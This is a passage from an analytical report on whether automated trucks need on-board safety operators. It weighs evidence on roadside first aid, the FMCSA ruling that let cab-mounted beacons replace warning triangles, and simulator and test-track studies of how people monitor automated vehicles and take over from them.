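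An automated vehicle that slows down early and clearly can therefore handle most crossings without anyone waving. But Lee and colleagues studied roads with a limit of about 50 kilometres an hour, and expected more explicit signalling at lower speeds, at close quarters and in deadlocks where someone has to give way. A jackknifed truck across two lanes creates that kind of deadlock. A person on foot can hold back one line of cars while another passes, or tell a motorist that someone is lying in the road. Truckers can also warn those behind them over CB radio. The crossing studies do not cover these actions, so they can't show that such actions are useless.

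### Drivers who are hurt or gone

All of this assumes that the driver is fit to help, but after a serious crash the driver may be unconscious, trapped or too shaken to act. When a truck collides with another vehicle, the trucker is often the person most able to help, since roughly seven in ten of those killed in American crashes involving large trucks are in other vehicles. But when a truck rolls over or hits a bridge support, the driver may need rescuing, and there would have been one fewer victim if the cab had been empty.

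Some drivers leave the scene. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Understanding the Increase in Fatal Hit-and-Run Crashes* (2026) counts over 900,000 police-reported hit-and-run crashes in the United States in 2023, or 15 per cent of all police-reported crashes. They injured about 243,000 people and killed 2,872, or 7 per cent of all road deaths. Hit-and-run crashes accounted for a quarter of pedestrian deaths.

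A driverless car that stops and reports a crash does better than a driver who flees, even if nobody on board can give first aid. This comparison favours robotaxis more than driverless trucks. From 2017 to 2023, hit-and-runs accounted for a third of pedestrian deaths in cities of over half a million people, but only 2.2 per cent of all road deaths in rural areas. Large trucks and buses made up 5.7 per cent of the vehicles in fatal hit-and-runs whose drivers the police later identified.

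Hit-and-run figures are not an argument against safety operators, though. Of the hit-and-run drivers who were identified, two in five had no valid licence, and nearly three in five were driving a vehicle they did not own. Earlier research cited by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety suggests that many people flee because they have been drinking. A licensed employee being recorded by the company's cameras has far less reason to flee, and the automated system may be driving instead of the employee.

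### Calling for help without a person on board

Automatic crash notification works even if everyone involved is unconscious. After a serious impact, the European Union's version, eCall, calls an emergency centre, sends the vehicle's position and opens a voice line. The EU has required it in new models of car and light van since 2018. A driverless truck's alert to remote staff does much the same and replaces most of the operator's job of reporting a crash, if the vehicle detects the impact and its connection still works.

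Treating the injured from a distance is much harder. In the Norwegian recordings, Bakke and colleagues found that emergency dispatchers advised only 35 per cent of the first-aid measures that ambulance crews later judged necessary. The dispatchers recognised 16 of the 26 patients who needed a clear airway, but only seven of the 23 who needed the recovery position. Bystanders who received advice were no more likely to give correct aid than those who did not.

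That may be partly because Norwegian bystanders were already willing to help. For measures that could save a life, all 20 callers who received guidance attempted first aid, compared with 18 of the 22 who did not receive it. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that telephone advice may be more useful in places where people tend to stand and watch.

Live video from a caller's phone seems to help dispatchers recognise that an injured person needs first aid. Idland, Kramer-Johansen and colleagues (2024), in *Can video streaming improve first aid for injured patients?*, studied 113 injured patients in Norway. Dispatchers recognised a need for first aid in 10 of the 12 cases with live video, against 49 of the 101 with sound alone. The researchers had hoped for 170 video cases, and with only 12 they could not show that video led to better first aid.

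A driverless truck already carries cameras, so its remote staff might spot problems that a telephone dispatcher would miss, but they would still need someone at the scene to give first aid. In a robotaxi, remote staff can speak to the passengers, who can press on a wound or turn an unconscious friend on their side. An empty truck has no passengers to help. The injured are probably in another vehicle, and a bystander helping them is more likely to be on the phone to the emergency services than listening to a speaker in the truck's cab.

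### How far the findings apply to a trained employee

Training seems to improve first aid. In the study by Idland and colleagues, ambulance crews rated the help as high quality for 41 of the 46 patients (89 per cent) with a trained bystander, compared with 64 per cent of those with a lay person. But the trained bystanders were police officers, firefighters and civilian first-aid responders, some of whom deal with injuries regularly. A safety operator might take a course and then go years without seeing a serious crash.

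Skills fade quickly without practice. *The effect of external bleeding control training courses*, a review of 12 studies in poorer countries, reports that knowledge and skill fell substantially within a few months in the five studies that retested participants. An operator who took a single course when hired might soon be little better than an ordinary motorist.

A simulation with building workers comes closer to an operator's situation, because the participants were employees who might have to treat an injured person at work. *Effects of an advanced first aid course or real-time video communication* put 90 employees and apprentices, in groups of three, in front of a staged casualty with a blocked airway and severe bleeding from the leg. All the groups had an advanced medical kit. Live video support from ambulance staff helped them control the bleeding, while a course taken beforehand did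 not seem to be as effective. If that holds on the roadside, an observer with a good kit and a video link could help more than an operator with a first aid certificate. A passer-by with a phone could get much of the same support, but would not have the kit.

Others have already proposed training professional drivers in first aid. People interviewed for *Post-crash management of road traffic injury victims in Iran* suggested training and equipping bus and truck drivers because they are often first at a crash. O'Connor and colleagues recommend training taxi and motorcycle-taxi drivers for the same reason. Their data show that being around casualties is not enough to make drivers give first aid. Taxis brought in about half of the Cameroonian patients, but the registry did not list a driver as the provider of care for any of them.

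Even a well-trained operator would often be one helper among several. Only 3 per cent of the Norwegian calls involved a patient with no bystander present, and Idland and colleagues excluded such patients. Studies that start with a bystander's phone call include few crashes on empty roads at night, where an operator would help most.

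## Trials of triangles, flares and cab-mounted beacons

Warning other traffic is the only task at the scene for which US federal rules set specific distances and time limits. Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) called the rule a de facto ban on driverless trucking, because a truck with nobody aboard cannot set out warning triangles. Aurora and Waymo, which was then developing trucks as well as taxis, asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead. FMCSA refused in 2024, allowed the lights under temporary waivers in 2025 and granted a five-year exemption in October 2026. It also admitted during this process that nobody has established whether triangles work.

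### What the rule requires

Most truckers meet the ten-minute rule with triangles rather than fusees, because triangles are reusable, have a longer shelf life and are less likely to start a fire, according to FMCSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Approval of a New Information Collection Request* (2025).

Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026) quotes the rule for placing warning devices on an ordinary road. One device goes about 10 feet behind the truck on the traffic side, one about 100 feet behind it in the centre of the lane or shoulder, and one about 100 feet in front. On a divided highway, where traffic approaches only from behind, all three go behind the truck, the farthest at 200 feet. If the truck has stopped within 500 feet of a curve, a crest or anything else that hides it, the driver must put a device 100 to 500 feet from the truck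 in that direction.

At motorway speed, these distances give drivers very little time. A car doing 70 mph covers about 103 feet a second, so it passes a triangle 100 feet from the truck about one second before reaching the truck. The gap is about two seconds at 200 feet and almost five at 500 feet.

On a straight road the extra second hardly matters, because drivers see the triangles from much farther away. In a test-track study for Waymo, drivers detected triangles on a straight road from an average of 429 metres by day and 481 metres at night, according to FMCSA's *Supporting Statement Part B Warning Devices for Stopped CMVs* (2025). A vehicle travelling at 70 mph covers those distances in about 14 and 15 seconds.

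A triangle can warn drivers of a truck they cannot yet see. Suppose a truck has stopped in its lane just beyond a crest, and drivers doing 70 mph can see only 250 feet ahead. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs about 390 feet to stop, and will hit the truck at more than 50 mph. If there were a triangle 300 feet behind the truck, the driver would see it while still 550 feet from the truck, which is enough room to stop. Michael Eaton, who opposed the exemption, told FMCSA that the point of triangles "is not simply visibility, but advance warning distance".

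On a typical articulated truck, a cab-mounted beacon is about 60 feet farther from a driver approaching from behind than the trailer's rear doors are, whereas triangles are set out behind the trailer. FMCSA noted that a beacon must therefore be visible from farther away than a triangle to give the same warning.

### The test-track study for Waymo

Aurora and Waymo's beacons face forwards and backwards, and flash at a different rate from the hazard flashers. The companies' 2023 application included two studies from 2022. Waymo paid for one, which the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran on a closed track.

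Forty-eight people took part, 24 by day and 24 at night. They came across a stopped truck in three places: on the shoulder, in the lane ahead, and on the right shoulder after a curve. The researchers compared how drivers responded to triangles and to beacons mounted 110 inches (2.8 metres) above the ground. They concluded that participants preferred the beacons as a sign of a stopped truck. But FMCSA found in the same report that eight out of ten participants said triangles were better for this purpose.

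The most worrying result came from the curve, where by day all 12 drivers who met the triangles detected and recognised the truck, but only 9 of the 12 who met the beacons did. At night, one or two of the 12 drivers missed the beacons there. FMCSA could not tell from the report whether it was one or two.

A gap of three drivers may well be chance. If the device made no difference and three of the 24 daytime drivers were going to miss the truck regardless, all three would fall in the same group about 22 per cent of the time (two-sided Fisher test, p = 0.22). Taken alone, 9 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 43 to 95 per cent. If the real gap were as large as the one observed, the study would have needed about 30 drivers per device at that spot to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming it.

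Federal law allows an exemption only if it would "likely achieve" at least the same level of safety, so Aurora and Waymo had to show that beacons were as good as triangles. The study was too small to prove either that beacons are worse on curves or that they are as good.

The participants were also unusually attentive. Someone who spots a triangle from 400 metres would probably have noticed a large truck without one. The motorists most likely to run into a parked truck are drowsy, drunk or looking at a phone, and they would be hard to test safely on a track.

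### Aurora's roadside study

Aurora tested its beacons in traffic on Interstate 45 in Texas. It stopped a truck on the right shoulder and used the truck's sensors to record more than 7,000 passing vehicles, whose drivers did not know about the study. The truck displayed beacons for eight minutes, then triangles for eight. Aurora repeated this on a straight stretch, a left curve, a right curve and beyond the crest of a hill, by day and at night. The beacons flashed for about 64 minutes in total.

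Aurora reported that motorists responded to each device at similar rates and distances, and that similar shares moved over to leave more room. Overall, the share who responded was 2.75 per cent higher with beacons. FMCSA objected that triangles did better in five of the eight scenarios, including the straight road both by day and at night.

This objection is weak because, if the two devices were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to three would occur nearly three times in four. The overall advantage for beacons isn't much stronger evidence. More than 7,000 vehicles passed in a little over two hours, almost one a second, so many drivers must have been following another vehicle. If a driver moves over because the car in front did, that isn't independent evidence of the beacon's effect. Each device was also tested only once in each scenario, for eight minutes, and a few slow lorries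 during one test could have changed the result.

The sensors also had a limited range, and Aurora acknowledged that some motorists may have responded before coming within it. Any such responses would be the earliest ones, which matter most for deciding which device gives more warning.

### Why FMCSA refused in 2024

FMCSA denied the application in December 2024 after receiving 51 public comments, of which 25 were broadly in favour, 25 raised concerns and one was neutral. It considered the beacons promising but thought the evidence was far too limited to justify a nationwide exemption for every company running automated trucks.

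Its best criticism was that neither study included a stopped truck with no warning device. A large truck on the shoulder with its hazard flashers on is already conspicuous, and drivers may have been reacting to the truck and flashers alone. If so, beacons and triangles would produce similar results because neither had any effect. A third group of drivers who saw only the truck and its flashers would have let the companies measure how much either device contributed.

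FMCSA also doubted that the curves were sharp enough to be a fair test. It looked up the left curve on Interstate 45 and found a posted limit of 75 mph, which implies a gentle bend. Neither report described the weather. The studies didn't vary trailer height, although a box trailer can hide lights that would be visible above a flatbed. A person apparently switched on the beacons in both studies, so the results could not show that an automated truck would do so itself.

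FMCSA also objected to how the companies had written their request. They wanted permission for "any configuration of similar effectiveness", which would have let each operator decide whether its own lights qualified. They didn't say how many trucks would use the exemption or which carriers would run them. FMCSA invited them to apply again with better-defined beacons, named companies and specific locations.

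### Whether triangles work

FMCSA held the beacons to a standard that triangles have never met. The agency concedes in *Warning Devices for Stopped CMVs* that there is "no consensus as to whether, how, when, and to what extent" warning devices affect how passing motorists behave. It has never run an experiment on the devices, so it has no baseline level of safety to compare an alternative against.

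FMCSA describes the results of three other studies as generally inconclusive or inconsistent. The studies are a 1973 trial of flares and triangles by Allen and colleagues, a 1980 study by Lyles, and a 1980 study by Knoblauch and Tobey. Allen's team found that during the day a triangle made no difference to the distance at which drivers noticed the vehicle, though the sample was small and some data were missing. FMCSA expects triangles to help more at night, which seems reasonable because they work by reflecting headlights.

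Researchers have to measure how early drivers look, brake or steer, and assume that reacting earlier is safer. Counting crashes would be more convincing, but it would mean leaving trucks unmarked on a highway, which would be unethical.

FMCSA has commissioned Virginia Tech to run the missing comparison with 256 drivers. Half will drive by day and half at night, and each will meet four stopped trucks, on straight and curved road, with and without triangles. Each truck will stick out into the lane, so the driver must steer or brake, and a research car may be coming the other way. Participants will wear eye-tracking glasses that record when they first look at the truck. Between encounters, they will do an unrelated task that they believe is the real subject of the study.

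The researchers based their sample size on a small effect. For daytime driving on a straight road, they assumed that triangles would increase the average detection distance from 413 to 429 metres. A vehicle travelling at 70 mph covers those 16 metres in about half a second. The study design varies the order of the encounters because a driver who has already come across one stopped truck will partly expect another.

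According to FMCSA's *Study of Warning Devices for Stopped Commercial Motor Vehicles*, if triangles have little or no effect, the agency may have to reconsider whether anyone needs to put them out. That would remove this part of the argument for an operator. The study's planned design doesn't include beacons, so even if it finds a clear benefit from triangles, it won't show whether beacons work as well.

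FMCSA announced the study in January 2025, two days before Aurora challenged the refusal in a federal appeals court, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA to Study Disabled, Parked Truck Roadside Warnings*. Aurora complains in *Standing Up for Safety* that hand-placed triangles are more than half a century old and that no research shows they improve safety. Aurora is right about the research, but the lack of evidence for triangles does not show that beacons work.

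### The waivers and the first ten hours

The lawsuit ended in a settlement, without a ruling. By October 2025 a new administration was in office, and it granted Aurora a three-month waiver to settle the case, according to Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026). Before the waiver, Aurora had relied partly on sending another of its trucks, with a person on board, to set out the triangles. FMCSA kept renewing the waiver until the exemption replaced it.

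FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) defines the beacons much more tightly than the companies had. They must be amber, meet a set standard of brightness and have redundant power supplies, so that a single failure cannot put them out. There must be at least one rear-facing light on each side of the cab and one facing forward. The lights must be at least 100 inches above the ground and no lower than the top of the mirrors. The truck may measure up to 122 inches across the lights, about 20 inches more than the width of a standard trailer, so that drivers behind can see the lights on either side of a trailer taller than the cab.

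The waiver allowed ten minutes to switch the beacons on, the same time a person has to put out triangles. It limited most driving to interstates and excluded passengers, hazardous loads, tankers, and double or triple trailers. Any other company with Level 4 trucks could join by certifying that it met the terms, and Kodiak did. States could not enforce conflicting rules, such as a triangle requirement, against interstate trucks covered by the waiver.

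FMCSA published Aurora's results for the first three months. Thirty-four trucks covered over 500,000 miles, and their beacons flashed for nearly ten hours in total. Aurora reported no faults and no collisions while a truck was stopped with its beacons on. By mid-April 2026, no company had reported such a crash under any of the waivers.

Ten hours without a crash is almost no evidence about the crash rate. When an event has not occurred, the statistical "rule of three" gives a rough upper limit on its rate, at 95 per cent confidence, by dividing three by the amount of observation. Here the limit is three crashes in ten hours, or one every three hours and twenty minutes. Parked trucks are almost certainly hit far less often than that, with or without triangles.

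A useful answer would take far more time. Suppose FMCSA wanted to be confident that drivers hit a beacon-equipped truck less than once in 10,000 hours spent stopped. This benchmark is hypothetical because the agency has no baseline for triangles. Meeting it would require 30,000 hours without a crash. At the pace of those first three months, each truck uses its beacons for a little over an hour a year, so a thousand trucks would need about 25 years. The 30,000 trucks that Aurora hopes to have on the road by 2030, according to Land Line, would need about ten months.

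FMCSA had earlier doubted whether the lights would come on and stay on in service, and the record settles that question. It doesn't show how many of the stops were just after a curve or a crest, where triangles should have the greatest advantage.

### The five-year exemption

Aurora applied for a longer exemption in the spring of 2026 and submitted the same two 2022 studies. FMCSA granted it from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031. Other Level 4 operators can use it if they notify the agency beforehand and certify that they comply. According to Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor* (2026), the beacons must now come on within five minutes of a stop and stay on with the hazard flashers. Operators must report any crash that happens while the beacons are on or should have been, and file yearly reports on failures. Each truck must keep to the roads and conditions in which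 its maker has validated the system, and it may not carry passengers or hazardous loads.

FMCSA had raised most of the important objections itself two years earlier. The waivers and the exemption dealt with some of them:

| Objection in 2024 | Response in the waivers and the exemption |
|---|---|
| Loosely defined lights | Fixed colour, brightness, position and backup power |
| Unknown companies with unknown equipment | Each company notifies FMCSA and certifies that it complies |
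| No monitoring | Crash reports and regular reports on faults |
| No proof that automated trucks would switch the lights on | A time limit, and three months in which Aurora reported no faults |
| No comparison with an unmarked truck | None; FMCSA's own study is meant to supply it |
| Too little testing on sharp curves and in varied weather | Limits on where the trucks may run, but no new trial |
| Trucks lying on their side | None; FMCSA answered that triangles fail too |

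FMCSA also read the evidence on drivers' reactions more favourably than before. According to Infobae, the agency found that motorists began to brake or change lanes farther from the truck when they saw beacons, and that at night they braked earlier and passed more slowly. Its 2024 refusal had cited the share of drivers who responded, not their distance from the truck when they did, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. But the missing comparison and the short testing times weaken the evidence on distance as much as the evidence on the share responding.

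The larger change was in which side had to provide the evidence. That decides the result when nobody knows how well the old device works. In 2024, the agency counted doubts about curves, weather and overturned trucks against the companies because they had not resolved them. In 2026, according to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026), the agency wrote that it had "no data suggesting" that beacons fail more often in such cases than triangles do. It also noted that no evidence shows that triangles substantially improve drivers' reaction times. Both statements appear to be true, but neither shows that beacons work as well as triangles.

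I think FMCSA's decision is defensible for straight interstates, where both devices are visible from far away. The beacon can also come on at once, while a driver may take up to ten minutes to set out triangles. The decision is much harder to defend for a truck just past a crest, where a warning 300 feet up the road could give an approaching driver time to stop.

### Objections and the court challenge

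Infobae counted 402 public comments on the application. The American Trucking Associations, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association and Waymo supported it. OOIDA, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety and the Truck Safety Coalition opposed it. The coalition called an exemption based on so little information "regulatory malpractice".

OOIDA argued that the studies could not cover the range of "curves, hills, weather, trailer types, failure modes and emergency conditions" that truckers face. It also wanted a reliable fallback for when complex systems break down. Triangles need no electricity or other equipment on the truck, so they remain usable after a fire or collision destroys the wiring, provided somebody can still reach them.

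FMCSA replied that triangles fall over, drivers place them badly, and a driver hurt in the crash may not place them at all. These points are fair, but the agency compared only how often each device fails, and when it fails also matters. Wind can topple a triangle behind a truck that is safely on the shoulder. If a truck overturns and blocks two lanes, its beacons may be out of sight when other drivers most need a warning.

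A truck with an operator could also use both beacons and triangles. The beacons would come on at once, and the operator would carry a triangle back to the crest a few minutes later. Neither 2022 study compared beacons alone with beacons and triangles together, which is the comparison needed to judge what an operator adds. The benefit is probably small on most stretches of interstate and substantial at a few bad spots. An automated truck with enough warning of a fault could avoid some of those spots by choosing where to stop, but one with a burst tyre or a dead engine may have little choice.

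The waivers also led to a lawsuit from another road user. Kostas Giannoulias, who hauls freight in a cargo van, petitioned the federal appeals court in Chicago on 8 September 2026, arguing that driverless trucks without triangles put people in much lighter vehicles at risk. FMCSA responded that Giannoulias lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because the claimed harm was speculative. It would occur only if Giannoulias met one of these trucks on an occasional trip to Texas, the truck had broken down, and the difference between the devices caused an accident.

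The court declined on 5 October to suspend the waiver while it considered the case. The same day, Giannoulias asked it to reconsider, citing internal documents and videos, some about employee safety, that a current Aurora employee had allegedly supplied. Aurora, which had not been a party to the case, asked the court to seal the material as proprietary. The petition challenges the waivers rather than the exemption that has replaced them, so even a win for Giannoulias might not restore the requirement to use triangles.

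The BUILD America 250 Act, a transportation bill that the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee released in May 2026, would allow cab-mounted beacons as a substitute for roadside devices. It would also forbid FMCSA from banning them later, as Reason reported before the committee took up the bill. This would protect the companies if a new administration opposed the beacons, but it would also prevent the agency from banning them if the crash reports turned out badly. That seems a poor idea when there is so little evidence.

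### The danger of placing devices by hand

Setting out triangles means walking along a road with traffic moving at 70 mph. Waabi, another developer of automated trucks, called this "extremely dangerous" in its 2023 comments to FMCSA. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Institute for Safer Trucking also warned of a "significant risk" to drivers, especially in bad weather or poor visibility.

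The closest available figures are for tow-truck workers. AAA Foundation's *Protecting Roadside Workers* (2023) reports that between 2011 and 2016 they died while working on the roadway at a rate of 42.9 a year per 100,000 full-time workers, compared with 2.9 for all other industries. Tow workers spend far longer beside traffic than truckers do, so the danger of a trucker's single walk to set out warning devices has to be estimated.

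A rough estimate of the risk assumes that a full-time year is 2,000 hours and that all tow workers' deaths occur in the tenth of that time they spend on foot near traffic. That gives about two deaths per million hours on foot. Setting out three triangles on a divided highway and collecting them again means walking about 800 feet, which takes perhaps four minutes, so the risk is about one death in every seven million stops. The real figure could easily be several times higher or lower, because a trucker alone in the dark has neither a tow worker's experience nor the tow truck's lights.

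So walking out to place triangles is probably not very dangerous at any one stop. But hardly any stopped trucks get hit either, and triangles are worth placing only if they prevent more harm than the walking causes. On these assumptions, if triangles save fewer than one life per seven million stops, the rule causes more deaths than it prevents. FMCSA's reaction-time study won't show whether they save that many, because it doesn't count crashes.

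Companies that want to remove the driver can cite this danger, but it equally supports putting beacons on every truck. Aurora suggested that FMCSA consider extending the exemption to ordinary trucks with human drivers, and noted that the exemption would cover Level 4 trucks even with a driver on board. So a safety operator in a Level 4 truck could stay in the cab on a straight road, and walk back with a triangle only when a curve or crest hid the truck. In 2024 FMCSA saw promise in sparing drivers the walk but had no data on beacons for trucks with human drivers.

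Other companies are trying to make warning devices easier for ordinary truckers to use. FMCSA has given Pi Variables a five-year exemption for LED road flares, which have no flame but must still be placed on the road by hand. Emergency Safety Solutions applied in August 2025 to use the truck's own lamps, flashing faster than usual, instead of triangles. OOIDA opposed that request too, in much the same words as it later used against Aurora, according to Land Line. Its objection to unproven lights therefore also covers trucks that its own members drive.

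### Spain's roof light and digital alerts

On 1 January 2026, Spain replaced compulsory warning triangles for ordinary motorists with the V-16, a flashing amber light that a driver can usually place on the roof by reaching out of the window. The change was meant to keep people from walking along the road after a breakdown. Somebody in the vehicle still has to switch on the V-16, but it otherwise works much like Aurora's beacon. Both give the warning from the vehicle itself, so drivers beyond a bend may not see it.

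Spain's V-16 beacon contains a mobile connection that sends the vehicle's position to the national traffic authority, which can pass it on to navigation services and roadside signs. A driver approaching a bend may then learn that a vehicle has stopped around the corner well before seeing it.

HAAS Alert, which sells digital warnings of this kind, likewise pointed out in its comments to FMCSA that hills, curves and weather limit any device that drivers have to see. An automated truck already has a position fix and a data link, so it could send an alert within seconds of stopping, or while still slowing down. At 70 mph, a warning one mile away gives a driver about 51 seconds, about ten times as much as a triangle placed at the full 500 feet.

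The alert reaches only drivers who have a suitable app or car and have it switched on, while a triangle works for anyone with headlights. The alert also fails if the crash destroys the truck's connection or there is no signal. The conditions for the beacons in FMCSA's first waiver don't require digital alerts, although the alerts could help most on the curves and crests where the beacons are weakest.

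Spain may also provide evidence that American researchers cannot get from experiments. It changed the rule nationwide on one day, so researchers can compare its records of collisions with stopped vehicles, and with people beside them, from before and after the change. Other things will have changed too, including how many cars receive the alerts, but the comparison would at least measure crashes rather than glances and braking distances.

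## Experiments on watching an automated vehicle and taking over

An operator has only seconds to take over a moving truck, compared with minutes to set out a warning triangle. Psychologists and engineers have run well over a hundred experiments on how well people take over. In most of them, a volunteer sits in a simulated automated car that drives itself for a while, and then the volunteer has to take control.

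### The steps of a takeover

Suppose an automated truck is approaching a stopped car that its sensors have missed. The operator must first notice the car, then understand that the truck won't brake for it. They must decide whether to brake or steer, which depends on what is in the next lane, and put their hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedal. Finally, they must steady a vehicle whose speed and position they did not choose.

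Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, divide the process in much the same way. They define take-over time as the time from the request or the hazard to the driver's first steering, braking or button press. This excludes the time needed to steady the vehicle, so a driver can record a fast time and still lose control.

Understanding what the vehicle will do is probably the hardest step for a safety operator, because a truck that is about to brake late looks the same, for the first few seconds, as one that won't brake at all. Waiting to find out loses time, but stepping in at every doubt interrupts manoeuvres that the truck would have handled. In *Do you trust me?* (2023), most participants did not intervene when the vehicle swerved or braked for a hazard that suddenly appeared. The researchers took this as a sign that participants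 trusted the vehicle after only a couple of hours on public roads. But the vehicle was already avoiding the hazard, so not intervening was reasonable.

The experiments also differ in whether the driver is alerted to take over. Most of the research concerns takeovers that the system requests, as at Level 3. A Level 4 truck needs its safety operator mainly when the system has missed a problem, so no alarm sounds.

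### Bainbridge's ironies

Psychologists worried about relying on people to monitor automation and take over from it long before anyone tested self-driving trucks. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These include checking that the automation is working and taking over when it isn't.

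Citing experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Operators also stop checking a system that has worked well for a long time, so they supervise automation less well the more reliable it is.

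Skill also fades, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner, overcorrecting and then waiting to see what happens. Takeovers tend to come when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. The same could happen in trucking as operators with years of ordinary driving give way to recruits who have mostly watched a truck drive itself.

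An operator who has not been controlling the process also lacks an up-to-date picture of it. Plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver can probably build a picture of the surrounding traffic much faster, but still needs to know whether a car is alongside before swerving.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast a failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically, which is roughly what a Level 4 truck does when it pulls onto the shoulder. If a failure takes several minutes to develop, a person has time to work out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concluded, nobody should build the process. This reasoning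 counts against relying on a safety operator to catch sudden failures, and equally against removing the operator from a truck that has no reliable automatic response.

### How quickly attention fades

Later experiments found that attention also fades in automated cars. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people monitor a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. The car passed vehicles stopped at intersections, some in dangerous positions that the automation could not detect. Participants pressed a button on the steering wheel whenever they saw a dangerous one.

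*Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that 22 young adults monitoring an automated vehicle detected 30 per cent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning. They also reacted more slowly as the drive went on. Participants said the monitoring was difficult and stressful, so laziness alone does not seem to explain the decline.

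The same researchers repeated the test with 60 licensed drivers, and their accuracy fell by 7 to 21 per cent over 40 minutes, according to Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019). Even in the first ten minutes, drivers caught at best about 88 per cent of the hazards.

These participants only had to press a button, and they knew what kind of hazard to look for. A safety operator does not know what form the next failure will take and may wait days for it. On the other hand, watching is the operator's job, and a mistake could kill someone. The experiments can't show which of these differences matters more.

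The test-track trial described in *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) used an even shorter drive to tire participants, who sat idle in an automated vehicle for seven monotonous laps of three minutes each. The laps were meant to induce "passive fatigue", which comes from having too little to do, so that the researchers could test whether a short conversation with a chatbot would counter it. A safety operator in a truck on an empty interstate can face the same conditions for hours.

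### How long people take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average take-over times, one for each group or condition, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because the tasks differed so much. The slowest group was responding to a 60-second countdown and had no reason to hurry. The mean was 2.25 seconds when a collision was eight seconds away or less, or when the researchers had told people to react as fast as possible.

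Variation in takeover times between people matters more for safety than the average. Claims Journal (2017) describes an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. The slow participants might have responded faster in an emergency, but an emergency wouldn't speed up an operator who takes 25 seconds because they have fallen asleep.

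The averages also leave out drivers whose simulated car hit the obstacle before they reacted, because they have no take-over time to record. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their averages too low and that their data can't be used to estimate the chance of a crash. They also cite studies in which people under time pressure took over quickly but then braked or steered dangerously hard.

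Nearly all the studies took place in simulators, and only five used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a more recent review, warns that times measured in real cars can differ substantially from those measured in simulators. People may feel less urgency in a simulator because they can't be hurt, so they could respond more slowly than they would in a real car.

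Many participants are also young and inexperienced drivers. The 41 people in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) came from a university and averaged 23 years of age and 3.6 years of driving. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, so age may not matter much, but driving experience might.

### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

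*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reported three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of them, 76 people supervised a car that appeared to drive itself almost perfectly, though a trained driver was controlling it from the back seat. The participants mostly kept their eyes on the road. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary object, either a balloon shaped like a car or a garbage bag. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it. With so few drivers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 39 per cent.

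The researchers had told the drivers that the system might not respond to objects in the lane, and 60 of the 76 drivers had received detailed classroom training. Drivers who looked away too often or for too long got a reminder.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed the videos to find the step at which drivers failed. Drivers first glimpsed the object from the crest of a hill, 11 seconds before reaching it. The lead vehicle then hid it until the car, travelling at up to 70 km/h, was about three seconds, or 60 metres, away. The typical driver showed surprise more than seven seconds before reaching the object, so most had noticed something in good time.

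The drivers differed in how long they then waited. After the test, 46 reported high trust in the car to handle the situation and 26 reported low trust. The median driver in the high-trust group began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds in the low-trust group. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group. About a third of these 21 never put their hands on the wheel, almost half never steered, and 95 per cent said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

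Drivers reported their trust after they had hit or missed the object, so the outcome may have influenced their answers. A driver who has just hit a balloon car has an obvious reason to say they expected the automation to stop. But the delay was recorded on video, and over-trust explains it better than inattention does.

This is evidence against the idea that an operator only has to stay alert. The participants were looking at the road and saw the danger, but still waited for the vehicle to act. A safety operator may be even more tempted to wait, because a good automated truck will have handled thousands of similar situations correctly.

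### Hands on the wheel and unannounced failures

In the obstacle test, drivers crashed about as often whether or not they had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of the 30 who had to do so crashed (30 per cent), compared with 12 of the 46 who didn't (26 per cent).

In a silent failure, the system stops working properly but does not detect the fault, so it gives no alert. Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025), in *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better During a Level-2 Silent Failure?*, found that drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after an average of 3.7 seconds, and those with their hands off after 8.5 seconds. All the hands-on drivers acted before the car drifted over the lane boundary.

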